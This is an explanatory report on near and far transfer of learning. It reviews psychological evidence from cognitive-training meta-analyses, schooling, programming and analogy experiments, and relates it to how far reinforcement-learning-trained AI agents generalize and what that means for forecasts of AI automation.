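# Near and far transfer in people and in trained AI agents, and what they imply for AI forecasts

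## What are near and far transfer, and why do AI forecasts depend on them?

Transfer of learning is the effect that learning one thing has on performance at another. Someone who can already drive a car learns to drive a truck more quickly, and mathematics lessons prepare a student for physics. Psychologists have studied transfer for more than a century, largely because formal education depends on it. Pupils learn in classrooms and from exercise books, and their teachers hope they will use what they learn at home or on the job. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now study transfer in the systems they train. Their findings bear on forecasts of how soon AI could do most kinds of work, because the further a skill transfers, the less separate training each kind of work needs.

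Near transfer is improvement on tasks that closely resemble the trained one. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, give the example of a garage mechanic repairing the engine of a new car model whose design differs little from earlier ones. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that share little surface content or context with the trained one. A chess player who has learned to control the centre of the board might try the same principle in investing or politics.

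Transfer can also be negative, meaning that training on one task makes performance on another worse. People who speak one language usually find a related language easier to learn than an unrelated one, but they also carry over sounds and word orders that are wrong in the new language. Perkins and Salomon regard negative transfer as mostly a beginner's problem, since learners correct such errors with experience.

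"Near" and "far" are rough terms, and Perkins and Salomon warn that they don't rest on any strict measure of closeness. Their example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves rings of different sizes among three pegs under fixed rules. Psychologists have retold it as a story about three monsters who pass crystal globes to one another under logically equivalent rules. Transfer between the two puzzles is hard to classify as near or far because they have the same structure but very different surface content.

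### Distance has several dimensions

By the early 2000s, psychologists had argued for a century about whether far transfer happens and were little closer to agreement. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) blamed this on how researchers compared their results. One experiment might test pupils on a new subject the same afternoon, another on the same subject a year later in a different building, and both would count as evidence about "far transfer". Barnett and Ceci proposed a taxonomy of nine dimensions along which a test can differ from the original learning.

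Three of the nine concern content, meaning what the learner carries over. The learned skill may be a fixed procedure or a general principle. The change in performance may be greater speed or greater accuracy, for example. Memory demands also vary. Sometimes the learner only has to carry out a skill on request, and sometimes the learner has to notice without prompting that an old skill applies, and then recall it.

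The other six concern context. An example from *Transfer*, a 2020 review of the research for biology teachers, illustrates all of them. A student learns basic genetics in an introductory course, then talks with a relative over winter break about the chance that the relative's baby will have brown eyes.

| Dimension of context | Learning | Use | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Basic genetics | Inheritance of eye colour | Near |
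| Physical setting | Classroom | Family gathering | Far |
| Time | This semester | Winter break | Fairly near |
| Purpose | Course work | Talk about an expected child | Farther |
| Social setting | One person learns | One person explains | Near |
| Modality | Reading and exam answers | Conversation | Far |

Half the rows lean near and half lean far, so a single label for the whole case would hide most of what might cause the student difficulty. Barnett and Ceci likewise called it misguided to estimate one effect size for far transfer from the research as a whole. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but also found that the critical conditions for many important questions had not been tested.

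The taxonomy names the dimensions of distance but gives no units for measuring them, and judgements of distance can be surprising. *Transfer* describes one experiment in which students applied what they had learned about bat wings to a new aircraft design, and another in which students failed to transfer one idea in a textbook section on evolution to a different idea in the same section. *Transfer* classes the bat-to-aircraft case as the nearer of the two because the underlying knowledge overlaps more. That is reasonable, but the judgement was made with both results known, and a sceptic could ask whether anyone would have ranked the two that way beforehand. Loose definitions make the problem worse. Dinsmore and colleagues (2014) cite a review of educational psychology studies from 2003 to 2009, many of which did not define transfer.

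### How developers make an AI agent

The AI systems in this report are language models that act as agents. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers usually set the weights in stages.

In pretraining, which comes first, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. In doing so, it picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and much else without being taught each one separately. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's weights so that it imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

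An agent does reinforcement learning in an environment, a simulated setting with its own observations, actions and scoring. WebShop, for example, is a text-based imitation of an online shop. The agent reads a page, writes an action such as a search or a click, reads the resulting page, and continues until it picks a product. It scores well if the product matches what the customer asked for.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, describe a common way to turn such scores into learning. The agent attempts the same task several times. The training procedure then compares each attempt's score with the average of the group:

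$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{mean score of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's scores}}$$

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts and succeeds in two, with a success worth 1 and a failure worth 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean, so the agent learns nothing from them.

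That weakness affects how much it costs to train new skills. Liu and colleagues found that a fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, almost never succeeded in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, and its success rate stayed close to zero even after extensive reinforcement learning. They had to fine-tune it on expert demonstrations before it could learn by trial and error. Building the environments also costs money, and may be impossible for proprietary software.

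After training, a model can also learn a new task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. It takes almost no effort compared with the other methods, so AI forecasts depend heavily on how many tasks it can cover.

### Three tests that share one name

AI researchers usually speak of "generalization" where psychologists speak of transfer, and they use the word for tests of very different difficulty:

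- New tasks in the same environment. An agent trained in one online shop gets requests for products that it never had to find in training.
- A new environment of the same kind. An agent trained to shop on Amazon has to shop on eBay.
- A different domain. An agent trained to shop has to solve mathematical problems.

Perkins and Salomon observe that all learning has to carry over to somewhat different circumstances, so no sharp line separates transfer from ordinary learning. If an agent is trained to shop on Amazon, doing new tasks in that same environment barely counts as transfer. Applying what it learned to shopping on eBay is near transfer, and applying it to mathematics is far transfer.

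The published terms do not consistently distinguish these. Liu and colleagues use "in-domain" both for the move from Amazon to eBay and for unseen tasks inside a single environment. They reserve "cross-domain" for tasks with substantially different tools, situations or goals, and they observe that much of the evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes comes from in-domain tests. In their own early cross-domain experiments, the agent's scores in unseen environments fell as training raised its scores in the environment where it practised. After the same training, an agent can therefore pass one test of generalization and show negative transfer on another.

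Some of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions apply to agents better than others. The passage of time matters little in itself, because an agent with fixed weights doesn't forget as time passes. Knowledge domain, purpose and modality still matter, and an agent may also meet unfamiliar tools or an unfamiliar screen layout.

To measure how far training carries, a researcher needs held-out environments, which serve for testing and never for training. Liu and colleagues, for instance, trained an agent in one of four environments at a time and tested it in the other three. The transfer ratio puts the outcome of such an experiment into one number. It is the average gain on the held-out environments divided by the gain on the trained environment:

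$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(b_i - a_i)}{b_0 - a_0}$$

Here $a$ is the score before training and $b$ the score after it. The subscript 0 marks the trained environment, and the subscripts 1 to $n$ mark the $n$ held-out environments. In an invented example, training raises an agent's success rate in a simulated shop from 30% to 70%, a gain of 40 percentage points. Its success rate in three held-out environments changes by +12, +4 and −4 points, an average gain of 4 points. The transfer ratio is therefore 4/40, or 0.1. A ratio of 1 would mean that scores rose as much on average in the held-out environments as in the shop, and a ratio below zero would mean that training in the shop lowered the average score in the held-out environments.

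This ratio can mislead. In the invented example, the average doesn't show that the agent got worse in one environment. Ten points in a puzzle also don't represent the same amount of skill as ten points in a shop, and the ratio can vary widely when the gain in the trained environment is tiny. Most importantly, the ratio depends on which environments the researcher holds out. It would be higher if they were three more shops than if they were three laboratories. Barnett and Ceci distrusted any single effect size for the same reason.

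### The forecasting question

Developers can teach an agent many skills by building an environment for each one. Forecasters disagree about whether developers will have to keep doing this. The dispute took its present form in an online exchange about AI progress in 2025.

One side likened the work to building expert systems, programs of the 1980s for which engineers questioned specialists and wrote down their knowledge as rules, field by field. Specialists now supply worked examples and test questions instead of rules, and the model is trained on these. On this view, the effort required is a sign that the model cannot learn as people do. A person does not need a replica of a shopping site to learn to shop, and covering every human skill with such training materials would be slow and prohibitively expensive. The first obstacle listed in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence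 explosion* (2026) is a similar worry, that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job.

The reply accepted much of the description but disputed its implications. A company that keeps identifying valuable skills its models lack, and builds environments to teach those skills in the next training run, might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if its models never learn as efficiently as people. Perhaps the models also don't need separate training for every skill. Anthropic's Claude models had been getting better at the video game Pokémon, apparently without training on it. Outsiders cannot confirm that the game was left out of training, because companies disclose little about their training data. Even if it was, practice on other games or on general computer use might explain the gain. If such transfer grows, companies would need to build fewer training environments,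 which would change the economics of automation.

The reply called this possibility "escape velocity", the hypothesis that broad enough training makes each new task need less and less training, until a few examples suffice. In-context learning would then do what reinforcement learning does now, and an agent could start a new job much as a new employee does. The rival hypothesis is that the training needed for each new kind of task plateaus at a substantial level. Developers would then still have to pay considerable sums to build environments for each new kind of work, even the thousandth.

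A plateau in transfer would not by itself keep AI from automating most work. The pace would depend on money, access to workplaces and how quickly developers can build training environments. AI can write some of those environments itself, so the cost of teaching an agent a new skill may fall even if transfer doesn't improve. Falling costs are therefore weak evidence of escape velocity. Better evidence would come from measuring how many attempts or examples agents need to reach a given level at an unfamiliar kind of task, and whether that number falls as their training broadens.

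Breadth of training here means how many kinds of task an agent trains on and how different they are, regardless of the number of examples. Training on a hundred tasks from each of a hundred fields is broader than training on ten thousand shopping requests, even though the number of examples is the same. Educators have long hoped that breadth helps people learn. The National Academies' *Learning and Transfer* links assumptions about transfer to the belief that it is better to educate people broadly than to train them for particular tasks.

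The 2025 exchange included a call for measurements but no measurements. The reply raised the question of whether a model's "generalization radius", or how far from its training tasks it still performs well, is growing as models get more capable and train on more varied tasks, or levelling off. It also raised the possibility that the radius depends only on how well pretraining has gone. In that case, training in more environments would improve an agent on the tasks they cover and on similar tasks, but would not increase the radius. The case for reaching escape velocity through broader reinforcement learning would then fail, even if each new generation of models generalized further than the last.

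If the distance between tasks has several dimensions, an agent's reach may grow quickly along one and hardly at all along another. The word "radius" can hide this because it suggests the same reach in every direction. A forecaster who finds that agents trained on some office software can now use other office software without extra practice still has to check whether those agents are getting any better at running a laboratory.

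## How rare is far transfer in people?

Many nineteenth-century teachers believed that studying Latin and geometry strengthened the mind and so helped pupils reason better about everything else. The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth doubted this. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), they tested people on one task, trained them on a related task until they had clearly improved, and then repeated the original test.

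In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a printed page that contained both *e* and *s*, and were then tested on whether they had also become better at spotting other details, such as misspellings. In another, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. With one exception, they improved less at judging other shapes than at judging shapes like those they had practised on. Their accuracy was uneven even within the practised task. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 square centimetres, but only 3.1 for an area of 42. That person made only ten guesses at each size, so chance could explain this gap, but Thorndike and Woodworth found so many similar gaps that chance probably doesn't explain them all.

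They concluded that practice on one task improves performance on another only where the two share "identical elements". An element could be a simple habit. For example, one participant noticed a tendency to guess too low and could correct for it with any shape. On this theory, near transfer should be common and far transfer rare, because dissimilar tasks share few elements. The theory's weakness is that nobody has an independent way to count elements. If two tasks turn out to help each other, a psychologist can usually find something they share.

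These experiments measured near transfer, although they are often treated as the founding evidence against far transfer. Thorndike and Woodworth did not test whether marking words helps with mental arithmetic, because they had already concluded from everyday observation and some preliminary trials that it doesn't.

### Training programmes built for far transfer

The largest body of direct evidence comes from studies of cognitive training, which means practising demanding mental tasks to improve thinking in general. Much of this training targets working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and manipulate it. People with more working memory tend to reason better and do better at school, so if exercises could enlarge it, the benefits should spread widely. Some early experiments reported large gains, but researchers who tried to repeat them often found smaller gains or none.

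*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined the results in a second-order meta-analysis. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, and a second-order one averages many meta-analyses and estimates how far they differ from one another by more than chance. This one covered 332 samples with 21,968 participants and 1,555 separate results.

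To put different tests on one scale, Sala and colleagues used a measure called Hedges' *g*:

$$g = \frac{\text{gain of trained group} - \text{gain of control group}}{\text{standard deviation of scores before training}} \times \left(1 - \frac{3}{4N - 9}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the total number of participants, and the last factor is a slight correction for small samples. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a *g* of 0.2 would mean the trained group gained about 3 IQ points more than the control group.

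The choice of control group matters a great deal because people who spend weeks on a programme that promises to sharpen their minds may expect to do better on the final test and try harder. If the control group stays at home, the comparison mixes this placebo effect with any effect of the training. An active control group spends the time on something else engaging and mentally demanding, such as memory exercises that never get harder. Sala and colleagues did not count control groups as active if they only watched videos or filled in questionnaires.

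Publication bias also inflates the average. A typical experiment had about 20 people per group, which is enough to detect a true effect reliably only if it is huge, around 0.8 or 0.9. Detecting an effect of 0.3 would take about 175 people per group. Small experiments that reach statistical significance have therefore often overshot the true effect, and journals are more likely to publish them than small experiments that found nothing. Sala and colleagues' main correction starts from the fact that this bias affects imprecise studies most. It fits a line

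$$g_i = b_0 + b_1 \times SE_i$$

where $g_i$ is the effect in study $i$ and $SE_i$ is its standard error, a measure of its imprecision. The intercept $b_0$ estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. A variant uses the square of the standard error, and where both versions gave implausible answers, Sala and colleagues estimated how many unfavourable results were missing and filled them in.

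They ran three models. One covered near transfer from working-memory training to other memory tasks, with 99 samples. Another covered far transfer from the same training to reasoning, language, processing speed and similar abilities, with 119 samples. The last added far transfer from video games, music lessons, chess lessons and "exergames", which combine mental and physical exercise, for a total of 233 samples. The average effects were as follows:

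| Studies included | Near transfer, memory training | Far transfer, memory training | Far transfer, all programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All control groups | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| All control groups, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only, corrected for publication bias | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Only the near-transfer effect remains after both corrections. Sala and colleagues used some discretion in correcting for publication bias. When the main test gave no evidence of an effect, they chose the estimate closest to zero, which favours their conclusion. But this makes little difference, because excluding passive control groups already reduces the far-transfer effect to 0.03 or 0.04.

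In the uncorrected comparison with all control groups, the benefit of cognitive training was only 0.12 standard deviations, or about 2 points on an IQ scale. A comparison limited to groups given a demanding activity could hide a real benefit, because that activity might itself improve people's reasoning.

Before any correction, near transfer was 0.45 in typically developing children, 0.55 in children with learning disabilities, 0.20 in adults and 0.29 in older adults. Sala and colleagues think these gains more likely came from learning to handle a certain type of memory task than from better working memory. If people's working memory had improved, their reasoning should have improved too.

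The estimated true variance in far transfer between kinds of programme was zero, so the differences among chess, music, video games and memory training were no larger than chance would produce. This goes against a common defence of the field. In a 2019 paper, 48 cognitive-training researchers started from the assumption that each kind of programme has its own pattern of effects, in which case the failure of one kind would be little evidence about another. Gobet and Sala replied in *Cognitive training* that researchers should test this assumption, and that their own tests had refuted it. They borrow an illustration from a statistics textbook, a table of 30 simulated studies of job satisfaction. A computer drew the results at random around a single true correlation of 0.33, and they range from −0.10 to 0.56. Readers can still find patterns in the table, such as stronger results in large organizations.

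The warning is a good one, but some programmes have too few good studies to show that all programmes have the same effect. Only three chess samples had an active control group. Their average effect was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.25, so a useful benefit is still possible. Video games in older adults had only four such samples. Sala and colleagues call the lack of far transfer "an invariant of human cognition", but they also concede that, strictly speaking, their findings apply only to the programmes and populations they examined, and this narrower claim is well supported.

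### How quickly the benefit fades

The commercial training programme Cogmed has enough studies on its own to show how results change as tests become less like the training. Its users spend five weeks recalling sequences that grow longer as they improve. Preschoolers, for instance, watch furry creatures on a screen and then click on them in the right order. Aksayli, Sala and Gobet (2019), in *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, collected 50 studies with 637 effect sizes and 3,059 participants.

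Across all memory tasks, trained people gained 0.44 more than control groups. When Aksayli and colleagues split these tasks by similarity to Cogmed's exercises, the average gain was 0.57 on those that closely resembled the exercises and 0.25 on the rest. On tests of attention, intelligence, language and mathematics, it was 0.05, with a confidence interval that included zero. The far gain was therefore less than a tenth of the gain on the closest tasks. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory predicts this pattern. The decline is steep, since the gain more than halves even among memory tasks.

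The Cogmed analysis isn't fully independent of the larger one, because Gobet, Sala and Aksayli worked on both and some of the same Cogmed experiments are in the working-memory data. But it does add evidence on whether general benefits take time to appear, as some supporters suggest. In the studies that tested people again later, the far-transfer effect was still 0.05.

The results for children fit the same pattern. In Sala and colleagues' data, working-memory training in typically developing children had a far-transfer effect of 0.13 against all control groups and 0.01 against active ones. The effect fell from 0.19 to 0.03 for music lessons and from 0.13 to 0.05 for chess lessons. For the chess figures, Sala and colleagues used strict inclusion rules and dropped 18 of the 24 studies in an earlier chess meta-analysis, mostly because the pupils had chosen to take part, the researchers had relied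 on questionnaires, or nobody had tested the pupils beforehand.

Researchers still disagree about whether learning music produces far transfer. *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement* (Gilbert and Kim, 2026) cites work that reports positive far transfer from music, including reviews from 2021 and 2022. It also cites two meta-analyses from 2020 that found no significant far transfer after accounting for study quality.

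### Arithmetic in the market and at school

Few people need to recall the order of animals outside a memory exercise, but arithmetic is useful almost everywhere. The economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo and their colleagues studied how well Indian children carry arithmetic from one setting to another, and published their results in *Nature* in 2025. According to MIT News' *Study in India shows kids use different math skills at work*, the researchers first posed as shoppers and bought vegetables from 201 children working in markets in Kolkata.

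A shopper might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out the two prices (16 and 21 rupees), add them and give 163 rupees in change. The children solved 95 to 98% of such problems by their second try. Yet on a standard national mathematics test, only 32% of them could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number, and only 54% could do two subtractions with two-digit numbers. A further study of 400 working children in Delhi found a similar gap.

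Schoolchildren had the opposite difficulty. Among 200 Delhi pupils who did not work in markets, 96% could solve typical problems with pencil and paper, but only 60% could solve problems set in a pretend market, even with paper and unlimited time.

A third study gave both groups the same tasks. With little time and no paper, 85% of the working children solved a market problem, compared with 10% of the non-working children on a problem of similar difficulty. On written division and subtraction, 59% of the non-working children answered correctly, compared with 45% of the working children. The working children seem to have relied on shortcuts such as rounding. For example, 43 times 11 is easier to calculate as 43 times 10 plus another 43. Banerjee attributes the schoolchildren's results to having learned a procedure without understanding it.

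The skills carried over poorly, although by the usual standards this should have been an easy case. The knowledge domain is the same in both settings, which differ mostly in what Barnett and Ceci would call purpose, physical setting and modality. The result suggests that people can fail to transfer what they know even when the content barely changes.

However, the study does not measure transfer the way a training experiment does. Nobody assigned children at random to work in a market, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and many of the market children also went to school. "Does not transfer" fits the schoolchildren's attempts at mental arithmetic well, but it is too strong for some of the other comparisons. About a third of the market children could solve a spoken or written word problem about buying vegetables without any aids, while fewer than 1% of the schoolchildren could.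 The market children were also only 14 percentage points behind the schoolchildren on the written sums.

### Schooling raises intelligence scores

The best evidence that broad gains are possible comes from ordinary schooling. People with more education score higher on intelligence tests, but part of the reason is that people who score higher stay in education longer. To separate the effect of schooling from this selection, *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined studies of three designs, covering 42 data sets and more than 600,000 people. It concluded that an additional year of education raises scores by roughly 1 to 5 IQ points. The gains appeared in every broad category of ability in the data and lasted across the life span.

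The size of the estimate depends on the design:

- School-entry dates. Children born a few months apart can fall on either side of a cutoff date, so that one has had a full year more of school than the other. This comparison gives 5.23 points per year.
- Changes in the law. When a government raises the minimum length of schooling, researchers can compare people before and after the reform. This gives 2.06 points per year.
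- Earlier test scores. Researchers compare people with different amounts of education after adjusting for how they scored as children. This gives 1.20 points per year.

Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Different areas made the change at different times, more or less at random, which makes the effect of the extra schooling unusually clear. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes an analysis of over 100,000 men who took an IQ test when they entered military service at 19. Each extra year of school had added about 3.7 IQ points.

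The estimate that relies on earlier test scores is much weaker. A childhood test measures ability imprecisely, so adjusting for it removes only some of the head start that abler people had. The rest looks like an effect of education. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, reanalysed one of the data sets, which follows people born in Britain in 1970. After they allowed for this error and for the coarse scoring of the adult test, the estimated benefit of higher education fell to 0.4 IQ points a year. Their criticism doesn't apply to the estimates from school-entry dates or legal reforms, which concern schooling at younger ages.

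Schooling therefore raises scores on tests that teachers don't directly teach. How much this counts against the claim that far transfer is rare depends on why the scores rise. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* discusses several possible reasons. School mainly teaches specific knowledge and skills, but some of that knowledge may give pupils better strategies for reasoning and memory tasks, and pupils also practise taking tests. Alternatively, years of demanding work may improve reasoning and working memory themselves. The first explanation fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory well, since schoolwork and intelligence tests would share many elements. Only the second would mean that schooling strengthens the mind in general.

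Sala and colleagues use the schooling results to argue that if years of education have only a small effect on general ability, a few weeks of training can hardly have a larger one. That is plausible, but the Cogmed experiments could not have detected a general benefit that builds up as slowly as schooling's. If schooling's benefit builds up evenly over a school year of about 40 weeks, five weeks of full-time school would add between 0.1 and 0.6 IQ points. The confidence interval for far transfer from Cogmed, converted to the same scale, runs from about −0.3 to +1.7 points, which includes both zero and that whole range.

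### Programming and reading

Learning to program is a harder case for sceptics of far transfer, because the reported effects are large and the courses are much narrower than a general education. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2018) combined 539 effect sizes from 105 studies. Students who learned to program gained 0.75 standard deviations more than control groups on tests of programming and 0.47 more on tests of other abilities. Among those other abilities, gains were largest in creative thinking, mathematics and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), and smallest in literacy and school achievement.

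A far-transfer effect of 0.47 is about four times the uncorrected effect of cognitive training, but it has the same two problems. Scherer and colleagues found significantly larger effects where the control group received no alternative teaching, and published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than 0.47, although corrections as small as those in Sala and colleagues' data would leave most of the effect.

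It is also unclear how far this transfer goes. Scherer and colleagues expected programming to help elsewhere because it shares subskills with other kinds of problem solving, such as breaking a problem into parts and testing a solution systematically. Someone who accepts identical elements can therefore say that programming and mathematics are closer than they look. The finding for creative thinking is harder to explain this way, but it is less settled. An earlier meta-analysis of only 22 interventions (Liao, 2000) put transfer from programming to creative thinking at −0.13. The programming studies rule out the claim that teaching never helps with tasks outside its own subject, but they don't show that it helps with everything, since the results for literacy were weak.

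The reading trial that Gilbert and Kim analysed is a rare test of whether a benefit in one school subject carries over to another. Researchers randomly assigned 30 schools in a large American school district to teach a reading programme for three years or for only the last of the three. The programme used science and social studies to build general frameworks that children could apply to new texts. Children who had all three years did better in reading, and 14 months after the programme ended they were also ahead on state mathematics tests.

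Gilbert and Kim estimated that better reading accounted for about half of the gain in mathematics. This is plausible because the mathematics test's published sample papers consist of word problems with no plain arithmetic, so a child who reads better has an advantage on every question. That half of the gain looks more like transfer of a shared skill than general mental improvement. The other half has no established explanation. Measures of the children's engagement with reading and their social and emotional learning did not change the basic result, and broad reading ability mattered more than knowledge of the lessons' topics.

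### Tests that miss faster learning

Nearly all of these studies test whether training makes people better at a new task straight away. The American learning researchers John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued in 1999 that this is the wrong test for much of what education does. People in such a test work alone and can't look things up, ask questions, get feedback or try again, as they could with a new problem outside the laboratory. Earlier learning may help mostly by making people faster at doing these things. Bransford and Schwartz called this benefit "preparation for future learning".

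In one of their examples, fifth-graders and college students both wrote poor plans for saving bald eagles from extinction. When the researchers asked what they would want to find out, the fifth-graders mostly asked about the eagles themselves, such as what they eat, while the college students asked about ecosystems and the kinds of specialist that a recovery plan would need. The college students were better prepared to learn what they didn't yet know. A test of the plans alone would have missed this, and might have suggested that their extra years of education had done nothing for them.

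Suppose two people both score 20% on a first test in an unfamiliar subject, but one needs five lessons to reach 80% and the other needs ten. The usual test would show no transfer from whatever the quicker learner had studied before. A measure of later learning would show that this earlier study had halved the number of lessons needed. Thorndike and Woodworth recognised this gap in their own method, noting that practice might leave a person no better at another task but still help them improve at it faster.

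Escape velocity predicts this kind of benefit, with each new task needing less training, whatever the agent's score at the first attempt. Null results on immediate tests are therefore weaker evidence against it than they seem, but they still count, because faster learning should eventually produce higher scores. If Cogmed had made children quicker to learn mathematics or languages, those still in school should have pulled ahead by the follow-up tests, and on average they did not. The children in the reading programme did stay ahead in mathematics more than a year after it ended. That trial did not measure how many lessons they needed for each new topic, so it is unclear whether they were learning mathematics faster or simply reading the questions better.

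## What makes far transfer more likely in people?

Learning to program and the three-year reading programme seem to have helped people with other subjects, while Cogmed and chess lessons mostly did not. To find out what makes the difference, psychologists vary how people learn something and then test them on a task that looks different. Their explanations mostly involve abstraction (understanding a principle apart from the example in which the learner first met it), breadth of training and expertise.

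### Learning the principle

In 1908 the American psychologist Charles Judd described an experiment in which fifth- and sixth-grade boys threw small darts at a target under water. Light bends as it leaves water, so the target appears to be away from its true position, and the error grows with depth. One group first learned this theory, while the other only practised. With the target under 30 cm of water, the two groups did about equally well, since all the boys still had to learn to throw the darts. When the depth changed to 10 cm, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, while the others kept making large errors.

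Judd published no scores and did not say how many boys took part. Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder tested the idea again in 1941 with 90 eighth-grade boys. They used air guns because darts tended to bounce off the water. A boy who aimed straight at the apparent target would miss by about 8 cm in the deeper water and 2.6 cm in the shallower water. Some boys got no explanation, some read a short account of refraction, and some read the same account plus a sentence about how deeper water moves the image further. The table gives the average number of shots each group needed before it could hit the target reliably.

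| Group | Target 15 cm deep | Target then 5 cm deep | Fewer shots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.1 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Explanation of refraction | 8.5 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Explanation with the sentence on depth | 7.7 | 4.6 | 3.1 |

In Hendrickson and Schroeder's experiment, the boys with the fullest explanation needed about 1.4 fewer shots than the uninstructed boys at both depths. The theory therefore helped them with refraction from the start but gave them no extra advantage when the depth changed, which differs slightly from Hendrickson and Schroeder's conclusion that theory helps transfer. The differences were also small for groups of 30. Only the gap between the top and bottom rows at the lesser depth is too large to attribute easily to chance.

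Psychologists often set Judd's view against Thorndike's identical elements, but the principle itself can count as an element that both tasks share.

### The radiation problem

The boys at the water tank only had to adjust a skill they were already using. Carrying a solution from one field to another is harder, and psychologists have mostly studied it with a puzzle devised by Karl Duncker. In the puzzle, a doctor cannot operate on a patient's stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way to it, while a weak ray would harm neither. The best-known solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that their effects add up only where they meet.

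In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) first had people read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they have mines that a large force would set off, so the general sends small groups down different roads to arrive together. Among people who read no story, 8% found the converging rays. Among those who read it and heard that it might contain a hint, 76% did. When the general in the story instead divided the army to put on a parade that the whole country could see, which is the same solution to a different problem, the rate was 49%.

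In another experiment, people memorised three stories, one of them about the fortress, in what they thought was a memory test. They then tried the radiation problem. Of the 12 people told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it, compared with only 3 of the 15 who weren't told. Both groups could recall about three-quarters of the fortress story, so forgetting can't explain the difference. Twelve of those 15 said it hadn't occurred to them to use the stories.

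*Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) gives typical rates for this kind of experiment. About 10% of people solve the problem with no story, 30% after reading one, and 75% once they get a hint. If 10% would have solved it anyway, roughly 20% used the story unprompted, and another 45% could use it but didn't think to.

A remembered solution can also get in the way. Gick and Holyoak found that 28% of people who had read no story suggested shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those who had read about the fortress. When people had to solve the general's problem themselves, many proposed sending small groups down a single road one after another. These people were more likely than the rest to suggest spreading the radiation over time (42% against 14%), which would not work because the tumour and the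 healthy tissue would still get the same dose.

### Why noticing a parallel is harder than using it

In 1983, the American psychologist Dedre Gentner set out structure mapping, the leading theory of how people use analogies. On this theory, a person lines up two situations much more by matching the relations between things than by matching what the things are like. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the army to the rays and the roads to the paths through the body. Soldiers don't resemble rays, but both would overcome the target if they could all arrive at once, and in both cases something prevents a direct attack. The person then applies the general's solution, which the medical problem lacks, and adapts it by dividing the rays.

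Two situations usually have many things in common, so the theory also has to explain which similarities matter. Gentner proposed that people prefer systems of connected relations, especially causal ones. Experiments support this: when people judge which of two similarities belongs in an analogy, they favour the one that connects to a larger system over an isolated match. The matching facts can also differ in detail. The mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays would destroy the tissue, but described more abstractly, both facts rule out a direct attack.

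All of this assumes that the person has both situations in mind. Recalling the old one is a separate step, and it seems to depend much more on superficial resemblance. Holyoak and Koh suggest that each feature of a new problem activates memories of situations that share it, and that a memory comes to mind once its combined activation is high enough. A problem about a doctor, a tumour and a ray shares hardly any features with one about a general, a fortress and an army, so it reminds people of hospitals and X-rays instead.

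One of their experiments shows how much more easily people notice a connection when two problems look alike. Twenty-one psychology students had a textbook that explained the radiation problem and its solution. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, they came to a laboratory and got a problem about an expensive lightbulb with a broken filament. A strong laser could mend the filament but would shatter the glass around it. Without any hint, 81% proposed using several weak lasers from different directions. Only 10% of a comparison group did, though that group had just ten students, from classes whose textbooks didn't include the radiation problem. Lasers and X-rays are similar enough for one to remind people of the other, even after several days and in a different setting.

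In a second experiment, Holyoak and Koh varied superficial and structural resemblance separately. Both affected whether people noticed the parallel. Once people knew about it, structural resemblance mattered more to whether they could use it.

Researchers disagree on what counts as structure. Gentner defines it by logical form, so a relation between several things is structural and a property of one thing is not. Holyoak and Koh call a feature structural if it affects whether the solution works. Having only one ray machine would be a structural difference under their definition, because it would rule out the converging rays. Their definition makes it clearer why beginners struggle. Beginners have to work out which features matter before they understand the problem, so they often search their memory using the wrong ones.

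### Comparing examples

If superficial features get in the way, learning the principle without them should help. In a 1983 follow-up, Gick and Holyoak had people read two stories and write down how they were alike. One was about the general, and the other was about a fire chief who has a ring of neighbours throw their buckets of water at a burning shed all at once. These people solved the radiation problem more often than people who had read only one relevant story, both before and after a hint. Those who described the shared principle well did best.

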